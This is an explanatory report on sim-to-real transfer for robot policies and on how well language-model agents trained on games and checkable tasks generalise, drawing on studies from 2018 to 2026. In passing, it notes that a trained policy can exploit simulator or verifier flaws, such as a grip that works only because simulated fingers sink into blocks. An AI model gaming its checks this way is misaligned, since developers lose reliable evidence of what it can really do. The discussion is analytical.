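The narrow range has little downside unless the real friction lies outside it, in which case the robot can't cope. The wide range works in both cases, but the robot squeezes an ordinary cup twice as hard as it needs to, which would be a problem with a paper cup. Even with the wide range, the policy fails to hold the slipperiest 6% of cups, because holding the most slippery ones would take 7.5 newtons and training maximises an average. The wide range is realistic. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which trains robot hands from human demonstrations, varies the hand's friction from 0.2 to 1.0.

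Good measurements allow narrower ranges. Tan and colleagues varied Minitaur's mass by only 20% either way because they had weighed it, but varied its inertia by 50% because they had only estimated it. They varied the battery voltage from 14.0 to 16.8 volts because it falls as the battery drains, and the delay from 0 to 40 ms because the computer's timing was irregular. They varied the floor's friction from 0.5 to 1.25, which is typical of rubber feet on carpet.

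Across a set of altered simulators, controllers trained with randomisation had a lower average return than those trained without it, but their returns varied less. On the real robot, randomisation helped with either set of sensor readings. With the four readings, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. *Walk These Ways* also recommends measuring fixed properties directly because needless randomisation makes a policy too cautious. Randomisation can also slow learning, as added noise did in the grid versions of *Pac-Man*.

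A policy with memory can partly avoid this problem. A robot that could feel the cup slip might start at 3 newtons and tighten its grip only when necessary. It would learn to do this only if friction varied widely in training.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

OpenAI tested this idea on a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in the palm to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand completed 50 successful rotations, dropped the block or went 80 seconds without a success. The researchers didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings also depended on temperature and air pressure, which would have been hard to simulate.

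The policy achieved a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand. If every rotation carried the same risk, those medians would mean a failure rate of at most 1.4% per rotation in simulation and about 5% on the hand. A modest rise in errors can therefore look like a collapse when a test counts consecutive successes. The ten real trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50.

The researchers then left out parts of the randomisation and tested the resulting policies on the same hand:

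| Left out of training | Average rotations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 |
| Noise in the observations | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Variation in physical properties | 3.5 | 2 |
| Delays, slack in the motors, small random forces and similar effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 |

Observation noise seemed to matter little here because a precise motion-capture system tracked the block. When the policy used cameras instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

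Randomisation increased the training needed to reach the same simulated performance from about 3 years of simulated experience to about 100, or from an hour and a half of real time to 50 hours. Memory also helped, as a policy without it managed a median of only 3.5 rotations on the hand. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds in simulation, the contents of the network's memory were enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

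The robot still failed in conditions that the ranges of simulator settings did not cover. It could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because Andrychowicz and colleagues had not varied the settings that govern rolling. The edge of an object also sometimes caught in a screw hole that didn't exist in the simulator.

### Widening the ranges automatically

A year later, OpenAI ran the same policy after changing parts of both the hand and the simulator. The policy's median on the real hand fell from 13 rotations to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) presents a way to avoid manually retuning the randomization ranges after every change like this.

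Training starts in a single simulator that matches the measured hand. From time to time, the program sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the policy does well enough, the range gets wider. If it does badly, the range gets narrower. Each range therefore grows only as fast as the policy can cope with it. These were the results on the block task, with 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each policy:

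| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original results | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, after the changes | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, fixed ranges from 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, widest automatic ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because those policies had the same training time and settings. The policy with fixed ranges did slightly better in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges made five times as many rotations on the physical hand. A team that chose between them by simulated score would have picked the one that did worse on the physical hand. The last policy also trained for much longer and on more computers, so its results can't be credited to its wider ranges alone.

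The gradual start also mattered, because policies trained from scratch on wide, fixed ranges learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further. Newer systems still introduce difficulties gradually. *DexMimicAnything*, for example, phases in random forces and hidden tracking markers over the first 12,000 of its 40,000 training rounds.

On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed the full test in two of ten trials and half of it in six. The full test was as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the robot had to estimate the angles from camera images instead, it never completed the full test. With so few trials, two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

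The effect of randomisation is clearest in the network that located the cube from camera images. Trained without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° on simulated images and by 129° on real ones, making its real-world estimates useless. Trained with varied lighting, colours and camera positions, it was off by 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

### Correcting the simulator with real flights

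Wide ranges suit a robot that can move carefully, but a cautious policy loses drone races. Swift, the system in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates. It also set the fastest time, by half a second.

The researchers did not randomise the drone's physics. They trained a first policy in a detailed simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes. They then flew the drone with that policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system recorded the drone's actual position, so they could compare its movements and its own position estimates with the simulator's predictions.

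The corrected simulator treated two kinds of error differently. Errors in the drone's movement were largely repeatable, so the simulator looked up the five most similar moments in the recordings and added their average error. Errors in the drone's position estimates were random, so the simulator generated new ones with the same statistical pattern. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps. A second round of flights and corrections made almost no further difference.

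Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other approaches in simulation. Once either the physics or the sensor readings became realistic, three other systems, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, could not finish a lap. Swift finished in every condition. This test favoured Swift, because the realistic sensor errors came from the same model used in its training. The other systems got further round the course when the researchers gave them that model too, but only Swift finished reliably.

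The corrections fitted one drone on one track, though the human pilots had also practised on that track for a week. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and it was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can carry on if the drone still works. Fifty seconds of data was enough to correct a good simulator for familiar conditions, but a delivery drone would fly over streets where nobody had collected data.

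The other option for the last step is to continue training on the robot itself, which avoids modelling errors but is slow. Tan and colleagues note that a walking robot can damage itself every time it falls. Correcting the simulator makes more sense when the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few recordings.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), simulator training has led to widespread industrial use of walking robots but has not yet spread to handling objects. The paper attributes this to poor touch sensors and inaccurate motor models. Differences between the two tasks also explain much of the gap.

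The ground hardly moves when a robot steps on it. If a foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the robot is slightly off balance and can correct itself on the next step. A block in a robot's hand moves whenever a finger touches it, so a small error in one contact changes where the next finger lands. After a few such errors the robot drops the block and can't correct the mistake with its next movement. A walking robot also keeps the same body, which engineers need to measure only once, while a robot that packs boxes meets new objects every day, including some that change shape when touched, such as bags and cables.

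Walking can be hard to transfer. Tan and colleagues point out that each change of contact between foot and ground can magnify a small modelling error. *Barkour* (2023), which tests agility in four-legged robots, reports a notable gap between simulation and reality in jumps and climbs at speeds above 2 metres per second. Standard randomisation wasn't enough for these movements, and varying the body's inertia, the motor model and joint friction proved critical.

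A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, just as it can exploit a verifier's. OpenAI's simulator, for instance, let solid objects sink slightly into each other when pressed together. If a simulated fingertip that has sunk into a block holds it more firmly than a real fingertip could, training will favour that grip.

Randomisation removes tricks that depend on one exact value of friction or mass, but not tricks that work at every setting because the simulator has the wrong kind of contact. *ConCent* (2026) says that in tasks where small details of shape decide success, both parameter fitting and randomisation have fundamental limitations when the simulated contacts have the wrong structure. The screw hole in OpenAI's robot hand is a simple example, since the simulated hand lacked the hole and no change to friction could have corrected that.

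### Recent scores for handling objects

The best recent results suggest that the gap for simple handling has become small. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to guide the randomisation, partly by judging how realistic the simulated images look. It compares success rates in simulation and on a real robot for three methods:

| Method | Pick and place, simulated → real | Stacking, simulated → real |
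|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomisation | 93.2% → 71.5% | 88.5% → 58.3% |
| Automatic ranges | 94.1% → 78.2% | 85.3% → 65.1% |
| DexSim2Real | 96.8% → 92.3% | 93.1% → 85.7% |

In pick and place, the three methods are within 4 points of each other in simulation but 21 points apart on the robot. In stacking, ordinary randomisation does better than automatic ranges in simulation but worse on the robot, as in OpenAI's experiment. The new method averaged 78.2% over six real tasks, which implies about 73% on the four not in the table. Those four included turning objects in the hand and using tools.

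Another approach is to leave the most delicate part of the contact to a conventional controller. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation decides where the robot should touch an object, and a controller that plans with a physical model works out the movements. In pushing trials, the system succeeded every time with most objects, including objects it had not trained on. It succeeded in 88% of trials on a harder task, pressing objects against their surroundings to reposition them. In a comparison on the real robot, a single policy that did everything succeeded 35% of the time, and the controller on its own never succeeded. The choice of where to touch seems to transfer from simulation better than a full set of movements.

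Other results are much worse. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five policies trained only on simulated data, with ten trials per task on a real robot arm. The best policy had an average success rate of 25%. It put a banana on a plate in four trials out of ten, poured successfully in three and hung a mug on a rack in one. The ranking of the methods and the relative difficulty of the tasks matched the simulation results. Some of these policies were already weak in the simulator, so transfer alone doesn't explain the low scores.

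The most publicised recent result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot running the model sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task lasted, so the result can't settle how reliable such robots are. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 4% of the time, a team would need about 74 trials in a row without a failure.

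The score is also not evidence about simulator training unless we know how the model was trained. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first Gemini Robotics model primarily on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. Version 2.5 may have been trained differently, but this is a good reason not to count the factory result as a success for simulator training.

Handling objects is still difficult for the Gemini models. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using the earlier version 2 and five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing one in may be harder because the robot first has to line up the threads. With simple grippers, the scores on three other kinds of task were between 74% and 90%. Version 2.5 raised success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from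 0 to 52% and at closing a toolbox from 0 to 93%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

### Where real data should come in

Researchers disagree about how far simulators can replace practice and demonstrations on real robots. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to develop as language models did, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Robots that have only imitated people are still unreliable, and Vedder thinks people can't keep correcting them by hand on every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the answer will be to rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there, and return the policy to the robot. He doesn't expect simulation to replace real data entirely, because the robot would still learn by imitation first.

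World Labs, a company that develops models of three-dimensional scenes, is building such a system. It bought the simulation company SceniX in July 2026. A week later, it announced in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that policies trained entirely in simulation transfer directly to several kinds of robot and task, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware. The second claim may be more valuable, because simulated scores have often ranked policies wrongly. World Labs has a commercial interest in both claims, so independent teams need to test them.

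The strongest objection is that a reconstruction can look exactly like the real scene and still get contact wrong, such as how a plug slides into a socket. *ConCent* criticises earlier systems of this kind for concentrating on appearance and overall shape. It uses one real demonstration to find the contacts that matter, then builds the simulation and the reward around them. *DexSim2Real* is evidence against this objection, since it used no real demonstrations and did better than methods that learned from them.

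Both sides use real measurements. Tan and colleagues took a robot apart to measure it, OpenAI matched its simulated hand to recordings of the real one, and Swift needed 50 seconds of flight data. World Labs advertises "zero real-world training data", but it records the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build the simulation. The two sides disagree over whether an hour on the robot is better spent building a simulator or collecting examples for the policy to imitate. A fair test would give two teams the same number of hours on the same robot and compare how well their policies handle new objects.

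A team can get some idea of how its simulator differs from the real robot by replaying actions. It records a sequence of commands on the robot, runs them in the simulator without any corrections, and compares where the object ends up. World Labs shows such a replay for packing a box, and OpenAI used one to calibrate its empty robot hand. If the simulated object ends up a little to one side, better measurements or a wider range of simulator settings may be enough. If the object stays upright in the simulator but falls over on the real table, the simulator probably models contact incorrectly, and the team should collect real examples before training for another 100 simulated years.

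## Judging language-model agents trained on games and checkable tasks

A robot policy trained from scratch in a simulator can learn only what the simulator contains. A language model has already been trained on text about chess, shopkeeping and broken locks before it plays its first game, so it may handle situations that its game training never covered. But game training changes the same network that stores this knowledge, so it can make the model worse at things it could already do.

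Games and checkable tasks usually give exact, quick feedback. If a model trained this way later fails at a different kind of work, poor rewards during training are unlikely to be the reason.

### How training changes a model's habits

A language model usually has several ways to approach a problem, and training changes how often it picks each one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe this with a simplified model. They assume that training continues until the only strategies left are those with the most support from related training problems. These strategies keep their original proportions. On a new task,

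chance of a suitable strategy = P(kept and suitable) / P(kept)

where both probabilities describe the model before training.

Suppose a model works backwards from the goal 40% of the time, goes through the cases one by one 30% of the time, asks for missing information 20% of the time and guesses 10% of the time. Nobody answers questions in the training games, so only the first two strategies win. After training, the model works backwards 57% of the time and goes through the cases 43% of the time. Its chance of choosing a suitable strategy rises from 70% to 100% on new tasks where both of these work, but falls from 20% to zero when it needs to ask a question, for example about a customer's vague complaint.

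Real training stops before any strategy disappears completely, but it can still help or harm performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The researchers also compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, and found that the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original 16, although a larger sample might have shown that the original model used it occasionally.

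### Three checks

These results suggest testing a model in three ways, before and after its game training:

1. Unseen games. New levels of the training games aren't enough, because they share the same rules.
2. Other kinds of task, including some that the model could already do well. Otherwise the test can't detect lost skills.
3. Long pieces of work with no exact answer, judged by the people who would use the results.

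The model should receive information in the same format throughout, because a change of format between two tests could easily hide the effect of training. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) present more than 360 text games for training and testing language models. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a survival game, showing it the surroundings in three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward from a grid of characters, 3.7% from pictures and 0.3% from the game's own list of coordinates.

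For example, a team might train a model on 50 games and hope to use it on a support desk. Its results could look like this:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New levels of the training games | 20% | 70% |
| Unseen games | 20% | 28% |
| Support cases with a known answer | 60% | 52% |
| Month-long customer accounts, judged by staff | 40% | 39% |

The model has mostly learned these 50 games, and the training may have made it worse at support. But with 200 separate cases in each test, the fall from 60% to 52% could easily be chance. By the formula used earlier for sales trials, the team would need about 600 cases per test for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, or fewer if it used the same cases both times. The last row is the hardest to measure because each account takes a month and staff may disagree about how well the model handled it.

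### Training in one environment and testing in three others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, ran the second check on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model in one of four text environments and tested it in the others:

- WebShop, where it finds a product that fits a request on a simulated shopping site;
- ALFWorld, where it does household jobs such as slicing an apple;
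- SciWorld, where it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory;
- Sokoban, a grid puzzle where it pushes a box onto a target without getting the box stuck.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had almost no skill there to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and trained the other to imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each with GRPO for 150 updates, repeated every run three times, and averaged the scores from the last part of training.

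These are the success rates for the second starting model. The last column gives the total score across the three environments the model didn't train in, as a share of what it was before.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Success kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 71% |
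| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | 74% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | 86% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | 91% |

Across both starting models, 16 of the 18 scores outside the training environment fell. The two exceptions were small gains in Sokoban. With the first starting model, success at shopping fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after training in ALFWorld, and to 15.0% after training in Sokoban.

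A more realistic training environment didn't help the second starting model keep its other skills. It kept more of them after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, than after training in ALFWorld, which imitates a home. It also did better in SciWorld after training in Sokoban, even though SciWorld's laboratory tasks look much more like housework than like pushing boxes around a grid.

However, the evidence for Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld is fairly weak, because it rests on differences of only 3.5 points in shopping and 3 points in the laboratory. With the first starting model, the two kinds of training lowered shopping performance equally.

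ALFWorld training produced the largest gain, and a model that learns more in training might also forget more. Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the length of the Sokoban training, which raised its gain from 35.7 to 68.4 points, above ALFWorld's 60.6. Compared with the model trained on ALFWorld, the resulting model was still better at shopping, with 36.9% success, but its success in the laboratory fell to about the same level, 9.7%. The amount learned may therefore explain some of the difference, but not all of it.

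Liu and colleagues think two properties of the training environment matter more than realism. The first is how much information the model has to read at each step. Observations averaged 3,114 characters in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. The second is how much planning the task needs, which they estimated from the number of steps per episode. They counted a failed episode as the maximum of 50 steps, so the estimate partly measures how often the model failed. It was also nearly the same in Sokoban (44.0), SciWorld (43.5) and ALFWorld (42.0).

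With only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking. The researchers call this evidence indicative, and they then tested the first property directly.

### Adding irrelevant detail

About half of the training episodes contained extra text that was irrelevant to the goal, such as a mention in a household task that the wall is blue. The rules, rewards and best actions stayed the same, but the model had to pick out what mattered. Domain randomisation works similarly when it varies the colours and lighting in a robot's simulator.

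With the first starting model, the extra detail raised the shopping score after ALFWorld training from 15.2% to 23.8%. The same training lowered the Sokoban score from 14.0% to 11.2%. Across all the combinations the researchers tested, 11 of 15 scores in environments not used for training rose, three fell and one stayed the same. Success in the training environments changed little.

The extra detail mostly reduced the damage from training. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its level before training, and the shopping score of 23.8% was well below the original 34.4%. The researchers also suggest details such as a monitor in the house that shows a random shopping page. A model trained with that monitor would get practice at reading shopping pages, so a better shopping score would be weaker evidence of a general skill.

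A team can add detail until success in the training environment starts to drop. It should then run the second check on tasks that have nothing in common with the added text.

Two other choices had large effects. After ALFWorld training, the second starting model succeeded at 30.5% of shopping tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, but at only 1.0% when it trained and answered without reasoning. This loss would have been hard to notice from the training task alone. With the first starting model, success in ALFWorld was slightly higher without reasoning (77% versus 73%). Models trained in WebShop also did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

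Imitation before reinforcement learning protected the skills it covered. Training in Sokoban cut the first model's shopping score by 56% but the second model's by only 11%. Sokoban wasn't in the imitation data, and after training in WebShop, the second model's Sokoban score fell by 36% of its original value, while the first model's rose by 2%. A team that knows which skills its agent will need can use imitation to protect those skills, but the agent may get worse at skills left out of the imitation data.

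### Evidence for and against transfer

Other researchers have found that training on games can improve a model's performance on other tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 of their text games and tested it on reasoning puzzles. Feng, Yin and colleagues trained a model on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, then tested it on mathematics and programming (*STRATAGEM*, 2026). Two studies are less encouraging. Pang and Wang trained a model on equations involving strings of digits and made the equations harder (*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, 2026). Nagar and Tan taught small models noughts and crosses and examined what had changed inside them (*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, 2026).

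| Study | Model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 text games | Reasoning puzzles: 56.0% before, 63.5% after |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Three games, with grades for reasoning | AIME 2024: 10% before, 20% after |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Sokoban | Shopping: 34.4% before, 15.0% after |
| Pang and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | String equations | About 90% in training conditions, 6% on the largest change |
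| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Noughts and crosses | 73% with the board described in words, 44% with it drawn in characters |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also describe two earlier positive results. In ViGaL, training on visual arcade games improved a model's scores on image-based tests of mathematics and other reasoning. In lmgame-Bench, training on Sokoban or *Tetris* helped with other games, planning problems and shopping tasks in WebShop.

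The lmgame-Bench result seems to contradict the Meta study, where Sokoban training made the model worse at shopping. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues had already trained their model to shop, so it had shopping skills that Sokoban training could weaken. Whether training on one task helps or hurts performance on another can also depend on the model, as it did for Qwen and Gemma after the same mathematics training. A claim that Sokoban training helps with shopping is therefore incomplete without the model and its earlier training.

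Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared training on text games with equally long training on 100 mathematics or 100 programming problems. On 3,100 puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, the model scored 63.5% after games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after programming. The small lead over mathematics depended on how much the model could write, and mathematics training did better with limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens.

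Part of the improvement may come from shorter answers. Before training, 22.6% of the model's answers hit the length limit, compared with 6.5% afterwards. An unfinished answer is usually wrong, so learning to finish could raise the score without better reasoning. The other two kinds of training also cut the number of unfinished answers, so this doesn't explain why training on games led to the highest score.

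The gain didn't extend to competition mathematics, where the average was 78.6% before training and 78.4% after. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to no change. These results come from one training run. The game test used new versions of the 100 training games, so it doesn't satisfy the first check, which requires games the model has never played.

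**Grading the reasoning.** Feng and colleagues rewarded more than winning. GPT-4 graded how general the model's reasoning was (φ, from 0 to 1) and whether it developed over the game (ψ, from −1 to 1). The training signal was

signal = game result × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where the game result is adjusted for how often the model usually wins in that role. Take a result of +1. If the model reasoned in general terms and built on its earlier conclusions, the signal is 1.2. If it relied on a rule of thumb about kings and queens and its reasoning got worse, the signal is −0.2, so training discourages the approach even though it won. Losing has an odd effect. With a result of −1, the good reasoning gets −0.8 and the poor reasoning only −0.2. The method therefore depends on good reasoning winning more often than it loses.

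On AIME 2024, the score rose from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers out of 30 to six. On AIME 2025, it rose from one correct answer to four. We can't infer much about the size of the gain from so few answers, but the score on a programming test also rose by about 10 points.

It's less clear how much the games contributed. An earlier method, SPIRAL, used the same games and rewarded only the result. On the AMC 2023 mathematics problems, the model scored 50% before training, 45% after training with SPIRAL, and 60% when GPT-4's grades for reasoning were added. When the researchers removed the grade for developing an argument, the score fell by 7.5 points. GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning may therefore have helped more than winning did.

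In Pang and Wang's equations, the model sees a short program and its output, and has to find inputs that produce that output. For example, a program might replace every digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 13, the first digit must have been 1 or 6 and the second must have been 3 or 8. A model that reasons this way can handle each digit separately, but one that falls back on guesswork and tries whole inputs in turn may have to test up to 100 numbers for two digits and a million for six.

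Training taught the model to work out the digits. On new programs of the same kind, it did so in 85% of its answers and got about 90% of them right. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the question asked for more solutions. But on the three harder types of question, it worked out the digits less than half the time and tried whole inputs instead, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy was 6% on the largest change, which used programs whose output was longer or shorter than the input.

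The rewards were exact and the model had learned a good method, so neither poor feedback nor an exploited verifier explains the failure. When half of the training questions had only one solution, the model used the good method almost twice as often on the harder questions, and its accuracy rose substantially. The single-solution questions resembled the test less than the original ones did, but they gave the model practice at reasoning with certainty.

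Nagar and Tan's models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they found the best move at most 8% of the time; afterward, they found it between 27% and 76% of the time. In the best model, the features that grew stronger mostly reflected facts stated in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. Features for threats and symmetry remained weak.

The model's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its score fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn with text characters. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, it picked the matching move only about 57% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because many positions have several equally good moves and a perfect player could switch between them. The models are also far smaller than those companies now use as agents, so the study is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how common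 it is.

The number of training tasks may explain some of the differences between these studies. Liu and colleagues trained in a single environment each time, whereas a model that trains on 100 games can't rely on a habit that works in only one of them. Pang and Wang also improved the results by adding a second kind of question. But no study has varied the number of games while keeping the model, the total training and the tests the same. It also matters whether a model tries the useful habit during training, since the small models with the broken key failed to learn a switch that they almost never tried.

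### Current models on long and open-ended work

The strongest models now do extremely well on unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A small model's trouble with noughts and crosses doesn't show how well these systems can play games.

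Models score lower on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test built from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. In an earlier test at Epoch, AI failed every task that one researcher tried to hand over.

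The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors to both leaders. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A model can score 65% and still produce little usable work. If a project plan has to get ten separate things right, and a model gets each right 65% of the time, all ten will be right in about 1% of plans, assuming the mistakes are independent. Mistakes usually cluster, so the true share would be higher, but an employer still needs to know how many complete pieces of work were acceptable, as well as the average score.

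The gap between 99.9% in games and 65% on office tasks doesn't measure how much harder it is to learn from unclear feedback, because the tests use different scales. Office tasks also require access to files and knowledge of unstated preferences and earlier decisions, any of which even a perfectly trained model might lack.

Business trials offer a clearer score over a long period. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and Anthropic has had its models run a small shop in its offices. The final amount of money is easy to count but leaves out goodwill and reputation. The model's weights normally stay fixed during the trial, so late rewards in the trial can't explain a loss, but the model may have overlooked what the sales figures showed.

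Models have also begun to control robot bodies, and simulating the body makes it easier to rule out some causes of failure. Suppose a model controls a simulated humanoid on ten tasks and succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true success rate is probably between 50% and 69%. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger.

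This humanoid exists only in a simulator, so a gap between simulation and reality can't explain the 40 failures. The model may have had little practice with that body. If the simulation keeps running while the model thinks, slow responses could also be a cause, as they are in real-time games. Using the model on a physical robot would add the sim-to-real gap to whatever caused these failures.

### Lee's argument about work with people

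Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that the sim-to-real gap explains much more than robotics. AI has progressed enormously in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. Lawyers, architects, salespeople and professors also use it, but Lee sees little sign that it will soon transform their work in the same way. Developers can build practice environments for mathematics and code, where a model can try something millions of times and get a reliable result, but they can't do the same for work with people. Lee therefore doubts the widespread prediction that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

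Lee's example from robotics is fair. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulator, and the robot then walked in the real world without further changes, but the same approach works less well for many other tasks. Training carries over even better in mathematics than in walking, because a proof that is valid in training is valid everywhere.

The argument combines the lack of a realistic simulator with the lack of a clear score, but these obstacles don't always occur together. A sales call has a fairly clear score, because the customer either buys or doesn't, but nobody can replay the call with a different opening. A developer could have a second language model play the customer. The agent might then learn to persuade a customer who is more patient than real ones, just as a simulated hand can learn a grip that works only on simulated blocks. Essays have the opposite problem, because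 a model can write any number of them but readers disagree about which are good.

The best reply to Lee is that a model may not need a simulator for every skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) argued that general models could overtake the specialised ones that robotics companies train on their own data. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that language models took the top two places in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. The index measures the odds that a system beats an older robot policy called π0. The leader's odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months.

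Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with speeding up this progress. Precise movements also improved sharply, after showing no measurable improvement the previous year. If skills in one area can carry over to another this quickly, the lack of a good simulator for law or sales may delay progress there less than Lee expects.

This answers the claim about simulators well, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about scores. Robot tasks are as easy to mark as many games, since a robot either puts the cup on the shelf or doesn't. The companies may also have trained their models on robot data, in which case less of the improvement would come from transfer. Playground, which sells evaluations, adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

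Results on professional work don't fully fit Lee's division either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, one of the easiest fields to simulate. This is only weak evidence against Lee, because the ranking compares models with each other and doesn't show which fields are improving fastest.

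### Other reasons for a slow effect on jobs

Lee starts by observing that AI has had a modest effect on most professions. Poor training feedback could explain this, but so could several other things.

Cost is the clearest example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Judging robots only by how many are at work would greatly underestimate what they can do.

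The same study partly supports Lee. Robots or language models can do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. The rest are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots don't have. Interpersonal work does lack a simulator, but it may also remain because people want to deal with another person or because the law requires it.

A single missing skill can also keep a model from doing a whole job. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* gives the example of slide presentations, one of a range of uses that were held back by poor image generation and quickly became practical once image models improved. Similarly, a model that can do nine-tenths of a lawyer's work might have little visible effect until it can do the last tenth, and then the effect could come suddenly. The delay would be weak evidence about how well the model had learned the rest of the work.

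### Separating feedback from the other causes

To show that feedback causes an agent to fail, researchers need to change only the feedback. They did this in the Python experiments with noisy verifiers and nearly did it in the *Doom* experiments, but those tasks were much smaller than a lawyer's or a shopkeeper's.

The rewards in the Meta study and the string equations were clear throughout, but the models still did badly on new tasks, so better feedback alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. Comparing mathematics with sales can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two fields also differ in how much text exists about them, how much developers have invested in them, and how serious a mistake is.

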